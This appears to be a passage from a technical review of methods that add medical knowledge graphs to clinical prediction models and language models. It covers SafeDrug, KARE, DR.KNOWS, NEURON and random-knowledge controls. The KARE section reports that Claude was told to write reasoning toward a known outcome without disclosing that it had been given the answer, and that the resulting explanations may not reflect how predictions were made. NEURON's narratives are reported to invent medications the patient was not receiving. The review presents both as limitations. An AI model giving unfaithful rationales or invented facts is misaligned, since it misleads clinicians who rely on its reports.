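Medical knowledge can also discourage certain outputs during training. SafeDrug, the model that Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *SafeDrug*, describe, recommends a set of drugs based on a patient's diagnoses and procedures. It learns from the prescriptions in MIMIC-III, which sometimes combine drugs with reported interactions. To counter this, training adds the penalty

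$$L_{\text{ddi}} = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\, \hat{o}_i\, \hat{o}_j$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the model's score for drug $i$, and $D_{ij}$ is 1 if drugs $i$ and $j$ have a reported interaction and 0 otherwise. If two interacting drugs score 0.9 and 0.8, the pair adds 1.44, since the sum counts it in both orders. Lowering the second score to 0.2 reduces this to 0.36.

The penalty applies only when the interaction rate exceeds a chosen limit, $\gamma$, and its weight grows with the excess. Below the limit, the model learns only to match the doctors' prescriptions. The list of interactions has 448 pairs of drug classes, rather than individual drugs, from TWOSIDES, a database of drug side effects.

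The table shows the effect of the limit. Jaccard similarity is the number of drugs in both the recommendation and the actual prescription, divided by the number in either.

| Limit $\gamma$ | Interaction rate | Drugs recommended | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.007 | 13.8 | 0.420 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 17.6 | 0.474 |
| 0.04 | 0.038 | 18.9 | 0.508 |
| 0.06 | 0.059 | 19.9 | 0.521 |
| 0.08 | 0.072 | 20.8 | 0.525 |

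The doctors' prescriptions had an interaction rate of 0.081. With a limit of 0.06, SafeDrug's rate was about a quarter lower than the doctors'. It also matched their prescriptions slightly better than GAMENet, the best earlier model, which had a Jaccard similarity of 0.507 and an interaction rate of 0.086. Stricter limits lowered SafeDrug's rate further but moved its recommendations away from what doctors prescribed. That isn't necessarily worse for patients, because the prescriptions contain some of the combinations the penalty is meant to prevent.

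These figures show that training reduced the listed combinations. They don't show that fewer patients would be harmed, because SafeDrug has no penalty for interactions missing from the list, and some listed combinations may be justified for a particular patient. Even with a limit of zero, some listed pairs remained. A program that checked each finished recommendation against the list could guarantee that there were none.

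The penalty also doesn't explain individual recommendations. Suppose SafeDrug recommends drug A and leaves out drug B, which interacts with it. The model may have learned to avoid the pair, or B may have scored low because the patient's record showed no need for it. The list of interactions affects the weights during training, but the model doesn't use the list when making a recommendation, so there is no log of a rule being applied. Retraining without the penalty could show whether B's score rises, but other scores would probably change too. A pharmacist's warning that A and B interact would still be true and useful, even if the interaction isn't why the model left out B.

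### Reasoning without training

Two papers from autumn 2026 do not train on patients' outcomes. The first, *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (Das, 2026), encodes what guidelines and other medical sources say about dengue, malaria and influenza. For each disease, every finding has fixed ratings for how specific and important it is, how strongly its presence supports the disease and how strongly a mismatch counts against it. The program compares the patient's findings with the expected ones, adds up the evidence and ranks the three diseases. It can show every number used in the ranking.

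However, the reported accuracy is for labels assigned by clustering, not for the ranking. The program summarises each patient in four scores for the disease being tested, including one for how complete the evidence is. K-means, a clustering algorithm, then divides all the patients in a dataset into two groups, labelled "disease" and "no disease". A patient's label depends partly on who else is in the dataset, so a trace of the ranking doesn't fully explain it.

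The table compares the F1 of these labels with that of Das's logistic regression, which did train on outcomes and was tested on separate patients. The last column is the F1 of a rule that flags everyone, calculated from the number of positive cases.

| Dataset | Patients | Reasoner | Logistic regression | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue A | 1,000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.695 |
| Dengue B | 1,523 | 0.634 | 0.682 | 0.812 |
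| Malaria | 2,190 | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.656 |
| Influenza | 4,569 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.493 |
| Dengue E | 989 | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.789 |
| Dengue F | 1,018 | 0.917 | 0.993 | 0.813 |

The reasoner did well on four datasets, but on Dengue B, which has mostly routine blood counts, it did worse than flagging every patient. The influenza result depends heavily on confirmatory tests. The PCR test matches the correct answers exactly, and the reasoner treats it as decisive. Removing PCR alone changed nothing, but removing both PCR and the rapid antigen test lowered F1 to 0.555.

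Even a complete trace needs careful reading. The program rates how well a finding matches the disease from 0 to 1. For a finding with a single measurement and a raw match of $q$, Das's formula simplifies to

$$IG = \sqrt{\frac{1 + q^2}{2}} \quad \text{when } q > 0$$

and to 0 when $q$ is 0. A raw match of just 0.1 therefore scores 0.71, and the next formula gives it 84% of the credit for a perfect match. The trace would report 0.71 accurately, but a clinician might well take it for a good match.

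Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, add a program that turns these results into rule traces and recommendations. For one patient checked for dengue, the trace lists concentrated blood and a low platelet count as supporting evidence. It records the white cell finding as observed but not supporting dengue, and the dengue antigen and PCR tests as not done. If a critical test is missing and the approved list has an entry for it, a rule recommends the test. The trace gives the rule's name, premises and conclusion.

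The distinction between missing and incomplete evidence affected the recommendations. When the researchers treated incomplete or non-supporting evidence as missing in 90 traces from 30 patients, the recommended actions changed in 20 traces. In ten of those, the program dropped an urgent review for a warning sign and advised fluids and rest instead.

They also audited 33,867 traces from 11,289 patients. Most checks, such as whether the numbers matched between files and whether each source existed, passed every time. Only the check on whether evidence was labelled consistently as observed or missing fell short, passing 99.29% of the time. When they inserted 450 errors, including invented test names and false patient facts, a checking program caught them all and accepted all 90 unaltered traces.

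These results show only that the traces are internally consistent. Das and colleagues state that the audit does not establish that the encoded medicine is right or that the explanations improve decisions. The traces are also incomplete, since some steps keep at most eight findings. The two clinicians on the team reviewed only the recommendation policy. Das and colleagues note that the dengue antigen test is useful mainly in the first seven days of illness, yet the printed trace for recommending it has no premise about how long the patient has been ill. Both papers propose using a language model to turn the traces into prose, but neither has tested this.

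## Supplying language models with knowledge from a graph

Language models take text as input, so researchers can add facts from a graph to the prompt, next to the patient's record. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for relevant material and gives it to the model along with the question. Researchers can update the graph without retraining the model, and a doctor can see which facts the model received, although it is much harder to find out how the model used them.

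### From triples to text

*Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) lists entities, triples, paths, subgraphs and summaries as forms that graph evidence can take. For the invented patient, a triple might become "diabetes raises the risk of septicaemia". A path might read "diabetes → raises the risk of → septicaemia → causes → organ failure", and a summary could condense dozens of such links into a paragraph.

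In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026), adding parts of the UMLS graph to the input of LLaMA 3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, improved its accuracy on two sets of biomedical questions by a relative 6–7%.

The main alternative is to train the facts into the model. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Clinical Relevance of Pretrained Language Models Through Integration of External Knowledge*, trained small add-on networks on UMLS triples and other medical sources, then attached them to three language models that had to infer a diagnosis from a cardiologist's comment. The accuracy of each model's first guess changed by less than one percentage point, and for one model it fell.

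Converting a graph to text may also lose some of its structure. Tomar, Tiwari and Saha (2024) report in *Towards knowledge-infused automated disease diagnosis assistant* that their model diagnosed diseases better when it received medical knowledge as a graph than in linear form.

### How KARE builds its summaries

KARE gives a language model summaries of parts of a graph. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Healthcare Predictions with Knowledge Graph Community Retrieval*, designed it after GraphCare to predict death at the next visit and readmission within 15 days. Its graph has three sources:

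- **UMLS.** For each medical concept, a program finds the 20 concepts that most often occur with it in patients' records, then takes the shortest paths between them in the UMLS. This gave 29,434 triples.
- **PubMed.** For each distinct set of concepts found in a visit, a program retrieves three abstracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, extracts up to ten triples from each, for a total of 259,938.
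- **Claude's own knowledge.** Claude receives the concepts from a visit and lists relations that could help to predict outcomes such as death. This gave 315,492 triples.

The UMLS therefore supplied only about 5% of the triples. Claude wrote or extracted the rest.

The researchers merged different names for the same thing, then divided the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected nodes. They ran the Leiden algorithm, which is partly random, 25 times so that a concept could appear in several different communities. This produced 59,832 communities. Claude then summarised all but the largest, both in general terms and with a focus on death or readmission.

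A summary can contain facts that are missing from the graph. The prompt includes a sample with three triples about obesity, hypertension, diabetes and cardiovascular disease. The sample summary includes the claim that cardiovascular disease is a leading cause of death, which is true, but a doctor couldn't trace it back to any of the triples.

### Choosing summaries for a patient

KARE scores every community for each patient. With the researchers' settings, the formula is

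$$(H_d + 0.1\,H_i) \times D \times (1 + 0.2\,c) \times (1 + 0.2\,v) \times (1 + 0.3\,t)$$

$H_d$ measures how many of the community's concepts appear in the patient's record, and $H_i$ measures how many appear only in the graph around those concepts. $c$ is the similarity between the summary and the record, $v$ is the average visit number of the matching concepts, and $t$ is the community's similarity to terms such as "end-stage" and "life-threatening". $D$ starts at 1 and falls when earlier selections have covered the same concepts.

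Suppose a community about septicaemia has $H_d = 0.4$, $H_i = 0.5$, $c = 0.6$, $v = 2$ and $t = 0.5$. Its score is 0.45 × 1 × 1.12 × 1.4 × 1.15 = 0.81. Once KARE has selected it, a second community with the same values and recorded concepts has a $D$ of 0.7 and scores 0.57, so KARE might select a community about diabetes next. KARE adds up to ten summaries to the record in this way.

The terms behind $t$ favour communities about dangerous conditions, regardless of the patient. In one of the paper's examples, a synthetic patient has heart failure, shock and two cancers. All eight selected summaries describe something that makes death or another poor outcome more likely. Claude predicted survival from the record alone, but correctly predicted death when it also received the summaries.

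Across all MIMIC-III test patients, the summaries raised the share of deaths that Claude detected from 6.4% to 14.2%, while it still classified about 94.5% of survivors correctly. This suggests that the summaries do not simply make Claude predict death more often regardless of the patient, a possibility that one such example leaves open.

### Training on reasoning and labels

For the full system, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first had Claude write a chain of reasoning for each training patient, based on the record, the summaries, two similar patients and the correct outcome. Claude wrote several versions and rated its confidence in each, and the researchers kept the highest-rated one.

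Mistral then learned two tasks from the same patients' data. It learned to reproduce Claude's reasoning when the input began with an instruction to reason, and to output only the label, 1 or 0, when the input began with an instruction to predict.

The table compares versions of the system against GraphCare and a GRU, a plain recurrent network. Scores are macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two possible outcomes) multiplied by 100.

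| Model | MIMIC-III death | MIMIC-III readmission | MIMIC-IV death | MIMIC-IV readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 50.7 | 61.5 | 76.4 | 62.2 |
| GraphCare | 58.3 | 64.1 | 80.3 | 65.5 |
| Mistral, labels only | 53.0 | 57.6 | 83.1 | 46.7 |
| With reasoning | 58.4 | 64.7 | 85.4 | 62.1 |
| With reasoning and knowledge | 64.6 | 72.6 | 89.6 | 71.9 |
| With similar patients as well | 61.3 | 73.7 | 90.4 | 73.8 |

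Adding the summaries to training that already included reasoning raised the score by 4 to 10 points. On MIMIC-III, 54 of the 996 test patients died. Mistral correctly predicted about 6 of these deaths when trained on labels alone, 9 with reasoning added, and 13 with both reasoning and knowledge. False alarms fell from about 54 to 24 and then 16. The best version still missed about three quarters of the deaths.

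Including similar patients lowered KARE's score for predicting death on MIMIC-III, probably because so few patients died that the nearest match among them was often not very similar. For this task, the paper's main results use the score without similar patients, 64.6, but they include similar patients in the other three tasks. If KARE had included them here too, it would have led RAM-EHR, the best earlier model on this task, by 1.7 points instead of 5.0.

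### Separating knowledge from reasoning

The ablation doesn't include a model given knowledge without reasoning, so it can't show how much the summaries would help by themselves. Jiang and colleagues did train such a model to predict death on MIMIC-IV, but they report only how its error changed during training. The closest comparison replaces the summaries with PubMed abstracts and leaves out the reasoning. Adding the abstracts changed the labels-only model's score by between −1.6 and +5.4 points, so medical text alone brought less consistent gains.

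The labels-only model is also a weak baseline. It scored 46.7 for readmission on MIMIC-IV, far below the GRU's 62.2, although both trained on the same patients. Training on reasoning raised the score to 62.1. Most of that gain may therefore have come from fixing a problem in Mistral's training that the GRU never had.

The "reasoning" row also includes some outside medical knowledge, because Mistral can learn medical associations from the explanations written by Claude, a much larger model.

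### What the sources contributed

Jiang and colleagues removed each source of the graph in turn and measured readmission prediction on MIMIC-IV. Removing the UMLS part lowered performance the least, and removing the part drawn from Claude's knowledge lowered it the most. They suggest that the UMLS part helped less because they had matched records to broad concepts, so that a heart attack might be labeled only as a cardiovascular disease.

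A simpler explanation is that the UMLS part had fewer than a tenth as many triples as Claude's, so we would expect removing it to matter less even if each of its facts were equally useful. Claude was also instructed to list relations that help predict readmission, the outcome in this test, whereas the UMLS was not designed for that purpose. A fairer comparison would give each source the same number of triples.

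If curated facts contribute least to KARE's accuracy, that accuracy is mainly evidence for using a large language model to teach a small one. A curated graph might still be useful in the same design.

### A label and a reason from separate runs

KARE can generate a fluent page of reasoning about a patient, but two features of its training mean that this reasoning may not reflect how it reached its prediction.

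Claude was given each training patient's outcome before it wrote the reasoning. Its instructions were to write steps leading to the correct prediction and not to mention having been given the answer. For a patient with septicaemia who died, Claude would stress the infection, and for a similar patient who lived it could stress the treatment. Mistral therefore learned to write arguments for a conclusion, which is a different skill from weighing evidence to reach one.

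Mistral also produces the label and the reasoning in separate runs. Suppose it outputs "1", for death, for the invented patient, and in another run writes that septicaemia and diabetes put the patient at high risk. The written reasoning can't have caused the label, because it was not part of the input when the model produced the label.

The same weights produce both the reasoning and the label, and training on reasoning improved the labels. Both outputs may draw on the same internal representation of the patient, in which case the reasoning could describe the prediction fairly well. But nothing in the design ensures this, and Jiang and colleagues found cases in which the reasoning ended in survival while the predicted label was death.

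They also tried training the model to write the reasoning and then the label in a single output. This lowered accuracy in predicting readmission on MIMIC-IV from 73.9% to 67.2%, and macro F1 in predicting death from 90.4 to 86.5. They conclude that the model learns each task better separately. Another possible cause is that Claude's reasoning always ended with the right answer, so the model could learn to copy the conclusion into the label. With a new patient, any mistake in the model's own reasoning would then carry over into the label.

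The joined version would let researchers edit the reasoning and see whether the label changed. It still wouldn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because a model can produce an answer from the record and then a justification for it. The separate version lets a hospital that only wants the label get it without waiting for the reasoning. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises KARE as slow because it generates reasoning.

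### How medical raters judged KARE's reasoning

Three medical students and one doctor rated 100 pieces of KARE's reasoning about test patients, 50 about death and 50 about readmission. In each group, 35 came with correct predictions and 15 with wrong ones. The raters scored each piece from 1 to 5 for consistency, medical correctness, specificity, helpfulness and resemblance to human reasoning.

Reasoning that accompanied wrong predictions scored lower on all five ratings. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that good reasoning is critical for accurate predictions. However, they defined helpfulness as how far the text supports the correct answer, so even a well-argued case for the wrong answer would score badly on it. Knowing the outcome could also have influenced the other ratings. The study didn't compare the explanations with those from any other system.

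The raters found the reasoning about readmission less human-like. The experts explained that readmission is hard to predict from these records, which lack even age and sex. Jiang and colleagues say that KARE outperforms clinicians at this task, but the evaluation collected ratings of explanations and didn't measure clinicians' own predictions.

In the paper's showcase example, the model's explanation of why a woman who has just given birth is likely to be readmitted is contradictory. The explanation first lists "other complications of pregnancy" among the conditions she shares with both similar patients. It then states that one of them didn't have this condition, and uses the difference as evidence for readmission.

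### DR.KNOWS and paths through the UMLS

DR.KNOWS is a better test of curated facts because everything it retrieves comes from the UMLS. In *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to help language models list a patient's diagnoses from a doctor's daily notes. A physician first reduced the UMLS's 270 relation types to the 107 most useful for diagnosis.

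A program finds medical concepts in the note, and a graph neural network computes their embeddings. The system scores the links from each concept by how well they fit the note, follows the best ones, and can repeat this once. It writes the resulting paths with arrows and adds them to the prompt used to generate three diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

The researchers tested this on annotated notes from MIMIC-III. The table shows F1 scores (×100) for the UMLS concepts in the models' diagnoses. The researchers fine-tuned the T5 models, which are small language models, but only prompted GPT-3.5.

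| Language model | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 25.3 | 27.4 |
| Clinical-T5 | 19.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 21.0 | 26.0 |

Paths from a curated graph improved every model's score by about 2 to 5 points, but the retrieval was inaccurate. In the best setting on MIMIC-III, only 19% of the concepts retrieved were among the patient's actual diagnoses, and 37% of those diagnoses were found.

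Two medical professionals compared GPT-3.5's answers with and without paths for 92 notes. They judged the reasoning correct for 55% of the notes with paths and 50% without. They found omissions in the diagnostic reasoning more often with paths (16%) than without (10%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The retrieved paths don't explain the answer either. For one patient, a path led to cirrhosis of the liver, a correct diagnosis that GPT-3.5 left out of its answer. Another path in the same prompt went from "drug allergy" to an allergy to a specific drug, although the note stated that the patient had no known drug allergies. A doctor who saw these paths beside the answer could easily assume that the model had used the first and that the second applied to the patient.

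### NEURON and the part it can't put into words

NEURON, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, uses a language model only for its explanations. The system represents each hospital admission by 32 numbers, computed from the positions of its diagnoses in SNOMED CT, and by counts of broader SNOMED CT categories. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, the 32 numbers raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.75, and adding the counts raised it to 0.77.

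SHAP then scores each feature by how much it contributed to the prediction for a particular patient. A language model writes the explanation using these scores, the patient's notes, text from SNOMED CT and a table of clinical thresholds.

No one can say what any of the 32 numbers means medically, so NEURON combines them into a single unnamed factor. About half of the gain in XGBoost's AUROC therefore came from knowledge that the explanation can't describe. The narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP score of the main features, but that calculation excludes the 32 numbers.

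A second language model, rather than clinicians, judged the explanations. It gave the narratives an average of 0.807 and a plain list of SHAP scores 0.558, but the four parts of this average moved very differently:

| Quality | SHAP scores | Written narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

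Almost all of the improvement was in how sensible and useful the text seemed. Even the faithfulness score is only a language model's rating of the text, and nobody changed the patient's data to see how the prediction responded. The researchers acknowledge that the narratives still contained invented information. In some runs, a smaller language model wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed that they were not.

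### Newer models with and without a graph

KARE's comparisons used language models from 2024, and the prompts may have lowered their performance. For example, Claude's prompt restricted predictions of death to patients at extremely high risk. With this prompt and only the patient records, Claude detected just 2.7% of deaths in MIMIC-IV. Stronger models also start with more medical knowledge, so a graph may add less.

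Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this directly with four OpenAI models in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. In one experiment, the models answered questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, with and without facts from PrimeKG. In another, they answered questions about invented drugs and diseases that existed only in a graph made for the study. A separate model searched the graphs. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

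| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, PrimeKG | Invented facts, no graph | Invented facts, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 82.0 | 22.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 |

PrimeKG made no clear difference to MedQA scores, even for the weakest model. The margins of error were 4 to 7 points, so a small benefit remains possible. The researchers conclude that the models had already learned what PrimeKG contains, and that hospitals should use graphs for private or very recent information.

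The experiment with invented facts shows that a model can use a fact it is given, but not that it can apply the fact to a complicated patient. Each question needed only a lookup, and in a related test a simple program without a language model also answered every question correctly. Both researchers work for the company that develops the graph database they used.

Real facts that were new to the models were harder to find than the researchers expected. They asked the models about 13 drugs approved in the United States in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. Without a graph, the models still chose the right drug about 84% of the time, often because its name indicated its type.

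Exam questions describe a patient in a few sentences, but hospital decisions depend on linking details in a patient's record to the right medical fact. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,200 questions, written from MIMIC-IV, that require this link. For example, a patient's blood tests might show failing kidneys with no matching diagnosis code, and the question might concern a drug that PrimeKG lists as unsafe for such patients.

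A language model did little better than guessing when it had only the patient's data or only the drug facts. Adding the facts raised AUROC by 0.194 more when the patient's data were present than when they were absent. In a related task, the model with the graph ranked the right one of five candidates first 57.5% of the time. Deleting the one relation that held the answer lowered its accuracy to the level it reached without the graph.

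However, adding PrimeKG to the patient's measurements did not measurably improve predictions of death. This matches the MedQA result and casts some doubt on whether KARE's gains would hold with a stronger model, although KARE selects its knowledge for each patient and trains on it. The drug questions are a more promising use for a graph, but their answers depend on PrimeKG's own relations, so a model that followed PrimeKG would score well even where the graph is wrong or out of date.

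## What happens when the knowledge is replaced with random knowledge

Most of the experiments described so far compare a model that has medical knowledge with one that has none, which can't show whether the facts themselves helped. Random-knowledge controls can, but their results conflict. Random ancestors made GRAM worse, while random gene groups did not measurably harm most cancer networks. These results are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "random" for several different experiments.

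### Three experiments that answer different questions

Suppose that a model predicts death from patients' records and a graph that includes (antibiotics, treat, septicaemia).

In a retraining control, as in the GRAM and cancer studies, one copy of the model is trained and tested with real knowledge and another with random knowledge. Comparing them shows whether correct facts help the model learn. During training, the copy with random knowledge can learn to ignore it.

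In a corruption test, researchers train the model once with the real graph, freeze its weights and then scramble the graph. This shows whether the trained model depends on the facts in the graph. But the model can't adapt to the change, so its accuracy may fall by more than the facts had added.

In an added-links control, researchers start with a graph of the patient's own record and add either links from an ontology or the same number of random links. Comparing the two shows whether the ontology links help because of what they connect, or because any denser graph spreads information further.

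Chen and colleagues replaced one end of some of the links supplied to ReTA, keeping its trained weights fixed. ReTA lost less AUPRC than a version without its learned policy for importing knowledge, and they present this as robustness. But a model that ignored its graph would lose no AUPRC, so the result is reassuring only if correct facts clearly help ReTA.

### Matching the random graph to the real one

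As with the randomised pathways, a random graph can do worse simply because it has fewer links or spreads them differently. Suppose diabetes has 200 links in the real graph and a rare disease has two. Scattering the links at random would give both diseases roughly the average number, which would change how much information the network mixes into each. It would also remove a possible clue, since diseases with many links are often common.

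Swapping the ends of two links avoids this problem. A program can turn (antibiotics, treat, septicaemia) and (insulin, treats, diabetes) into (antibiotics, treat, diabetes) and (insulin, treats, septicaemia). Both new facts are false, but every entity still has the same number of links.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* shows how much the choice of control matters. Its networks learn to detect the direction of a moving edge. One network has the wiring of a fly's visual system, with 45,669 nodes and 1.5 million links, and another has the same number of links placed at random. After five training steps, the fly network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698. The fly network also seemed more efficient, with about a third of the random network's activity.

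But both networks had started from weights trained on the fly's wiring. When they started from the same random weights instead, the difference in error vanished. The fly network still had slightly lower activity, but this advantage also vanished when each node in the random network had the same number of incoming and outgoing links as in the fly.

Even the stricter control was incomplete. Its 250,000 swaps left at least two thirds of the links unchanged, and the comparison covered only the first ten training steps. *The Mechanism Matters* describes a more thorough version, with ten swaps for every link.

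### Corrupting a graph after training

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested four non-medical models after corrupting their knowledge graphs. RN and MHGRN answer commonsense questions by combining a language model with paths from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). KGCN and RippleNet recommend music or films using a graph of facts about the items.

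The researchers trained each model with the real graph, froze it and then changed the whole graph in one of five ways:

- **Relation swapping** exchanges the relations of randomly chosen pairs of links.
- **Relation replacement** gives a link the relation that a separate scoring model rates least likely.
- **Rewiring** replaces the second entity with one that was not a neighbour of the first.
- **Deletion** removes all but ten links.
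- **Learned replacement** uses reinforcement learning to find unlikely relations that keep the model accurate.

The table shows accuracy on the two question sets, CommonsenseQA (CSQA) and OpenBookQA (OBQA), and AUROC multiplied by 100 for the recommendations. The first row is for models without a graph.

| Graph | CSQA, RN | CSQA, MHGRN | OBQA, RN | OBQA, MHGRN | Music, KGCN | Music, RippleNet | Films, KGCN | Films, RippleNet |
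|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Relation swapping | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Relation replacement | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Rewiring | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 56.0 | 53.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
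| Deletion | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Learned replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that a graph can change drastically with little effect on performance. That conclusion is too broad for CommonsenseQA, where all four simple corruptions removed the benefit of the graph. Only learned replacement, which was trained specifically to keep the model accurate, preserved part of it. This result shows that a graph that looks wrong to people can still help the model, but it is not evidence that a random graph will.

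The OpenBookQA results are more troubling, because both models kept nearly all of their advantage over the model without a graph even when the entire graph had only ten links left. When the researchers instead replaced the graph's contribution to each answer with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4. So 4.4 of the 6.0 points it had gained came from something other than the facts available when it answered. Training alongside a graph may have improved the rest of the model.

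The recommenders needed links but not the names of the relations. Deleting the links removed the whole benefit, while swapping or replacing relations had almost no effect. Linking to the wrong items also made RippleNet perform worse, but KGCN's performance barely dropped.

The researchers then tested whether people found the models' explanations sensible. For questions that MHGRN had answered correctly, they took the path with the most attention for each possible answer. Three people rated from 0 to 1 whether each path made sense and whether it was relevant to the question and answer.

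| Graph | CSQA, makes sense | CSQA, relevant | OBQA, makes sense | OBQA, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Learned replacement | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

One path from the original graph gave "handwritten" as the antonym of "print", while the altered graph linked the two words with "not desires". Relevance ratings were low even with the original graph, so correct facts didn't guarantee useful explanations. The raters agreed with each other only slightly (0.19 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated paths to wrong answers, which probably lowered the relevance scores.

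### Random facts for language models

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the retraining control to five systems that add facts about the people, places or things in a text while fine-tuning a language model. Each system received either facts matched to the text or random facts from the same source, in both training and testing. Some also received Gaussian noise (random numbers).

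Across 12 datasets, matched facts were no better overall than random ones. The table shows F1 scores multiplied by 100 for five of the comparisons.

| System and task | No added facts | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical names | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| KeBioLM, finding disease names | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 | not tested |
| KeBioLM, finding gene names | 83.8 | 84.0 | 83.3 | not tested |
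| ERNIE, classifying entities | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |

Half of the datasets came from medicine or biology, but the models only had to find names of things such as diseases, chemicals and genes in text. They were not tested on clinical tasks such as predicting what will happen to a patient, where knowledge about causes and treatments might be most useful.

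The versions with random facts also had some real knowledge, because ERNIE had already trained on matched facts before fine-tuning and LUKE had trained on Wikipedia text with its entities marked. Fu and colleagues limit their conclusion to fine-tuning and acknowledge that adding knowledge during pre-training has had some success.

The researchers suspected that the facts were too numerous and complicated for the models to use, so they tried much simpler ones. For a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, the added fact was "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal". Matched facts helped on FewRel, a dataset in which the model must identify the relation between two entities in a sentence. F1 was 84.9 without added facts, 87.3 with matched ones and 83.4 with random ones. On another relation dataset, TACRED, F1 was 5.5 points higher with matched facts than with random ones, but the runs with random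 facts varied so widely that this gap is uncertain. In entity classification, the gap was only 0.4 points. Whether the facts were correct therefore mattered much only when they were simple and relevant.

### Coronary disease with ontology links and random links

Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *KAT-GNN*, predicted coronary artery disease in 53,567 patients from a Taiwanese hospital database, 11.7% of whom developed it. Each patient's diagnosis graph connects visits to the diagnoses recorded at them. The researchers added links between the 3% of diagnosis pairs that their method rated closest in SNOMED CT. As a control, they added the same number of random links instead. They did the same with a graph of laboratory results, using 5% of pairs, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

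| Graph and score | No added links | Random links | Ontology links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses, AUROC | 0.7564 | 0.7594 | 0.7649 |
| Diagnoses, AUPRC | 0.3070 | 0.3202 | 0.3244 |
| Laboratory results, AUROC | 0.9227 | 0.9234 | 0.9244 |
| Laboratory results, AUPRC | 0.6710 | 0.6550 | 0.6652 |

The ontology links beat the random ones in every row, but often only slightly. On the diagnosis graph, random links alone produced about a third of the gain in AUROC and three quarters of the gain in AUPRC. Density therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in AUPRC, although Lin and colleagues write that the gains come from meaningful relations rather than density alone. For laboratory results, AUPRC was highest with no added links.

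The comparison also favours the ontology slightly. The researchers tried six amounts of ontology links, from 1% to 10% of pairs, and compared the best amount with random links. They matched the total number of links but don't report matching the number per diagnosis.

The method as printed may also link the wrong diagnoses. It defines the distance between two diagnoses as the depth of their closest shared ancestor in SNOMED CT, then links the pairs with the smallest distances. But closely related diseases normally share a deep, specific ancestor, while unrelated ones share only a general category near the top. Unless the researchers counted depth upwards from the diagnoses, their ontology links would connect the least related pairs, and the small advantage over random links would need another explanation.

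### Larger effects in biology

In *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Passigan, Zhu and Ning (2025) used a graph neural network with an extended version of PrimeKG to predict how a drug changes the activity of 978 genes in a given type of cell. They scored the predictions by the correlation between predicted and measured activity for the 50 most strongly affected genes.

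For drugs with a chemical core that was absent from the training data, the network scored 0.708 with the real graph and 0.537 with shuffled links, while a plain network without a graph scored 0.683. The real graph therefore added only 0.025. Most of the drop after shuffling was damage from misleading links, so it overstates the value of the knowledge. False neighbours can corrupt a drug's embedding, including what the network would otherwise have learned from the drug itself. It is unclear from the description whether the researchers retrained the network after shuffling, which affects how much it could have adapted.

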